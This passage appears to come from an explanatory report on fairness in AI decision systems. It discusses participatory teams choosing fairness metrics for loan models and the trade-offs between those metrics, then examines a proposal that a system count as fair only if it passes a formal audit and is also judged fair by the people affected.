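A few members dominated the third team's debate. The team chose the same two metrics as the first team but put counterfactual fairness first, after one participant argued that a model should remove the influence of gender and age before doing anything else.

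Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that people without technical training can reach a consensus. All three teams did, which is encouraging after so many surveys that found only disagreement. But every team agreed by combining metrics, and none had to build a model that satisfied the combination. Suppose a model ignores gender and approves 70% of men and 60% of women with similar jobs and savings. It satisfies counterfactual fairness but not conditional statistical parity. The simplest correction would be a lower cutoff for women. But then a woman just above that cutoff would lose her loan if the bank recorded her as a man, so the model would fail counterfactual fairness. The teams may still disagree when a developer has to choose between metrics.

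The participants were also young, with an average age of 28, and none of them was waiting for a loan. A negotiation that included refused applicants, savers and the bank would probably have been harder.

Both this method and *WeBuildAI* take a lot of participants' time. Eight of the 23 participants in the food study completed only the first session or two. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations lead to nothing. Amsterdam's Participation Council had good reason to tire, since the city long ignored its advice. The Borda method could work on a much larger scale because models do the voting. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using it for AI systems assembled from many people's models, but the researchers built and ran their own systems centrally and did not try the method.

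### Requiring both an audit and the judgement of those affected

In September 2026, Lindermayr and colleagues presented a way of combining formal and public standards. They argue that a system is fair only if developers can verify its formal fairness at every stage, from the data to the decision, and the people subject to its decisions judge it to be fair.

The two conditions would catch different failures. The bar exam model might satisfy many of the people who read its longest explanation, but it would fail an audit. Oak Bank might pass an audit but still seem unfair to its applicants, because it sends refusals from an address that does not accept replies. A prejudiced majority could not force the bank to adopt a discriminatory model, because that model would fail the first condition, but the majority could block a fair model by rating it badly.

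The proposal does not settle whether the audit should use equalized odds or predictive parity, or what the pass mark for the assessment should be. The result of the assessment will also depend on whom the bank asks. Wang, Harper and Zhu found that people rate an algorithm as less fair when it decides against them, so a bank that refused most applicants could fail the assessment however well it treated them. The bank could allow for this by comparing refused applicants with people refused under another procedure, and by asking for reasons as well as ratings.

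Nobody has yet tested the proposal. Lindermayr and colleagues describe their project as in an early theoretical phase and have no data. They plan to review the literature, hold workshops with researchers from several disciplines and interview people such as caseworkers and applicants about one type of decision. Experiments and surveys would come later. Their first task is to find out how people believe a particular AI system works, because they expect people to judge its fairness by those beliefs, even mistaken ones.
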